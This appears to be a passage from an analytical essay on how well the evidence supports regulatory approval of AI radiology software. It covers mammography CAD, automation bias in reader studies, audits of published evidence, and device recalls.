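The Second Look calculation considered each correct mark in isolation, but in practice radiologists saw it among many false ones. Lehman and colleagues estimate that even if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic figure, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly all the marks to keep recalls at an acceptable level, so they could easily dismiss correct ones too.

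Enriched test sets also made the trade-off between extra cancers found and extra false recalls look better than it was. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women who developed cancer after an apparently clear screen. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and false recalls rose from 16.9% to 23.9%, or about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. That ratio would be about 350 to one if only two in every 1,000 women had a cancer of this kind, which is close to the rate of interval cancers in MASAI.

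Those figures may not show any improvement in skill either. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, both pairs lie on nearly the same ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.64. This would mean the radiologists had only become more willing to recall women, which they could have done without the software.

Radiologists may read differently when they know that software will check them. The two-step design of the Second Look study could not detect this because it counted only the changes made after the software's marks appeared. The same radiologists had recalled 13.3% of women in the months before the study, but during it they recalled 16.6% before seeing the marks. The FDA treated this gap as ordinary variation, and it may have been. The recall rate rose by a similar amount, from 10.1% to 13.2%, at the seven facilities that installed ImageChecker.

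Finally, the calculation assumed that a missing mark did no harm. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion without calcifications if the software had not marked it.

Today's special controls would catch some of these problems, because an unchanged AUC in the reader study would normally count against the software. The software has also improved. Qure.ai's readers made fewer false positives with qXR-Detect, and PRAIM and MASAI give good reason to think that modern AI can help in breast screening. However, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists used the software.

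### Do readers catch the software's errors?

Regulators can accept a less accurate tool if they assume a clinician will correct its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues ran the clearest test of that assumption, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

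| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists left more than half of the errors uncorrected. The experiment was limited because the product was invented and because comparing good advice with bad doesn't show how well the readers would have done with no advice.

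The results were milder in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share did not change for very experienced readers. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. A plausible reason for the difference from mammography is that an expert can examine a flagged blood vessel and dismiss it, while a BI-RADS category is a judgement with no single feature to check. False flags are also easier to correct than omissions.

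Warning users that a tool is unreliable may not prevent errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In a pathology experiment, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to make errors on hard cases, which the average did not show.

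A reader study can also miss over-reliance on AI if it scores only how readers categorise a case and not how they manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast cases alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS categories. But in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

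The FDA clears triage tools without reader studies, but a tool that only changes the order of the queue could still change how radiologists read the examinations. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting examinations by suspicion gives radiologists a list with an unusually high share of cancers, which may unconsciously shift their threshold for calling something abnormal.

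Readers can also reject the software's advice when it is right, which Brady and colleagues call "algorithmic aversion". Saini and colleagues argue that a clinician's ability to override the software is not an adequate safeguard by itself. They recommend having clinicians form their own view before seeing the AI's advice, where feasible, and monitoring how often they disagree with it. In 2002, the Second Look label already included an instruction to read the images independently first, so the instruction alone is probably not enough.

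### Different readers, different benefits

A reader study usually reports the average gain, which can hide large differences between readers. If four of ten readers gain 0.10 in AUC, four stay the same and two lose 0.05, the average gain is 0.03. The software may pass the manufacturer's test even though two of the ten readers did worse with it.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* reports a study of 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 kinds of finding. Most of the radiologists read 30 cases with AI and 30 without. They gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each finding, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one. According to Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu's summary in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (2025), strong readers stayed strong with AI, but weak readers did not necessarily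 improve. This result gives hospitals little reason to count on AI helping their least experienced staff the most, as they often hope it will.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found a similar pattern. Junior clinicians using AI were still less accurate than senior clinicians using it, after adjustment for image type.

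The FDA's requirement that readers in a CADe/x study resemble the intended users therefore matters a great deal. But a study with 18 readers provides little evidence about any one type of reader, and a hospital whose staff differ from the average may get a different result.

### What the published evidence covers

Researchers often sort studies of diagnostic tools with a hierarchy that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991. For the pneumothorax flag, the levels would look like this:

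| Level | What a study measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical performance | Whether the tool gives the same result twice on one X-ray |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | Its sensitivity and specificity |
| 3 | Effect on the diagnosis | Whether radiologists' diagnoses improve |
| 4 | Effect on treatment | Whether patients get a chest drain sooner |
| 5 | Patients' health | Whether fewer patients deteriorate or die |
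| 6 | Effect on society | Whether the benefit justifies the cost |

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied it to 173 CE-marked products, using papers published up to March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed paper for 34% of the products. Another 35% had evidence only at levels 1 and 2, and 31% had at least one paper at level 3 or above. In 2020, the corresponding figures for 100 products were 64%, 18% and 18%.

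That is real progress, but the count is based on what each paper measured, not on how well the product did. Only 16% of the newer papers were prospective, and 45% were independent of the vendor, down from 49% of the older ones. Part of the progress may also come from the second count leaving out products that had disappeared from the market.

American audits give lower figures. Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed FDA documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. The documents reported prospective testing for 5%, clinical testing for 29%, and testing with a human user for 8%. The last figure is roughly what the rules would produce, even though people are supposed to supervise this software, because few devices on the list are marking or scoring tools, the main types that need a reader study. The audit suggests that the FDA asks for few reader studies, not that companies are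 avoiding them.

Evidence about patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices on the FDA's list to registered trials, and three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind. These are probably undercounts, because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, which are unlikely to include trials that began after clearance.

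Japan has a similar gap. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of 20 approved radiology products, and none of the inserts fully described the test patients. Studies of doctors using the products consistently showed improvement, but none broke the results down by patient or doctor characteristics.

### What recalls add

Manufacturers recall devices to correct problems, so recalls might show whether weak testing leads to trouble later. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

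*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between clinical performance studies and recalls. Among 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8% of those without such a study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices whose documents gave no information about these studies had a recall risk 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

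The type of product may explain some of the disagreement. In the data from Ren and colleagues, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. A scanner recalled for a faulty part, with no clinical study, would strengthen the link they found between missing studies and recalls, even though a reader study would not have detected the fault.

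The most common problem among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues examined involved how people used them, which fits the concern about clinicians going beyond the intended use. But recalls are a poor measure of accuracy. A tool that gradually misses more cancers may never lead to a recall, for the same reason that misses seldom reach the FDA's adverse event database. The low recall rate for standalone software could mean that the software works well or that people don't notice its errors.

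### Do riskier products have stronger evidence?

Nobody has properly tested whether the requirements predict how tools perform in practice. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, all in class II, so its data can't be used to compare the American risk classes. About half of the devices had details of a study in their summaries, and six had a randomised trial. Ren and colleagues did not analyse risk class, though they list it among the factors that could affect recalls.

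Antonissen and colleagues grouped the European products by body part, type of scan and function. Chest products had the most evidence at level 3 or above. Brain products were the largest group, but most had low-level evidence or none. The researchers attribute this partly to the many tools that only measure volumes or draw outlines. That pattern is consistent with requirements that rise with the software's role. But brain imaging also includes stroke tools, which are near the top of the IMDRF grid, so grouping by body part mixes low-risk and high-risk products.

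The evidence for individual products doesn't closely follow their class either. Second Look, in class III, reached the market without a study showing that radiologists found more cancers with it, while IDx-DR, in class II, went through a prospective trial with 900 patients. IDx-DR worked without a clinician reading the images, so its accuracy clearly needed testing, whereas Second Look could leave much of the work to the radiologist. Autonomy may therefore be a better guide than class to how much evidence a product has, though two products don't prove it.

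### How much do the audits miss?

The audits may miss evidence that was never made public. Antonissen and colleagues note that manufacturers' files under the MDR are not public, so a notified body may have read a sound study of a product that has no published paper. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that FDA summaries can also be incomplete, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove weak oversight.

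This is a fair correction to the headline figures, but it is less reassuring for hospitals, which have to choose between products without seeing the files. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish good results, so a product with no paper after several years on the market deserves some suspicion. Antonissen and colleagues encourage manufacturers to publish the data they collect after sale, which would test the reply directly.

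The other reply is that regulators check that a device is safe and performs as its manufacturer states, and never promised that it would improve health. Whether it is worth using is a question for hospitals, insurers and later trials. This seems right for a triage flag or a measuring tool. It would be unreasonable to require a trial with deaths as the outcome before a company could sell software that measures a nodule.

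The reply is weaker for mammography marking software, because its stated performance was the problem. The FDA accepted that Second Look would cut missed cancers by at least 26.2%, and that using it as labelled would not cause radiologists to miss more cancers. Neither of the large American studies reported separate results for Second Look, so they don't directly refute its figure. But if such products had worked that well, a comparison of more than 600,000 mammograms should have found some sign of it.
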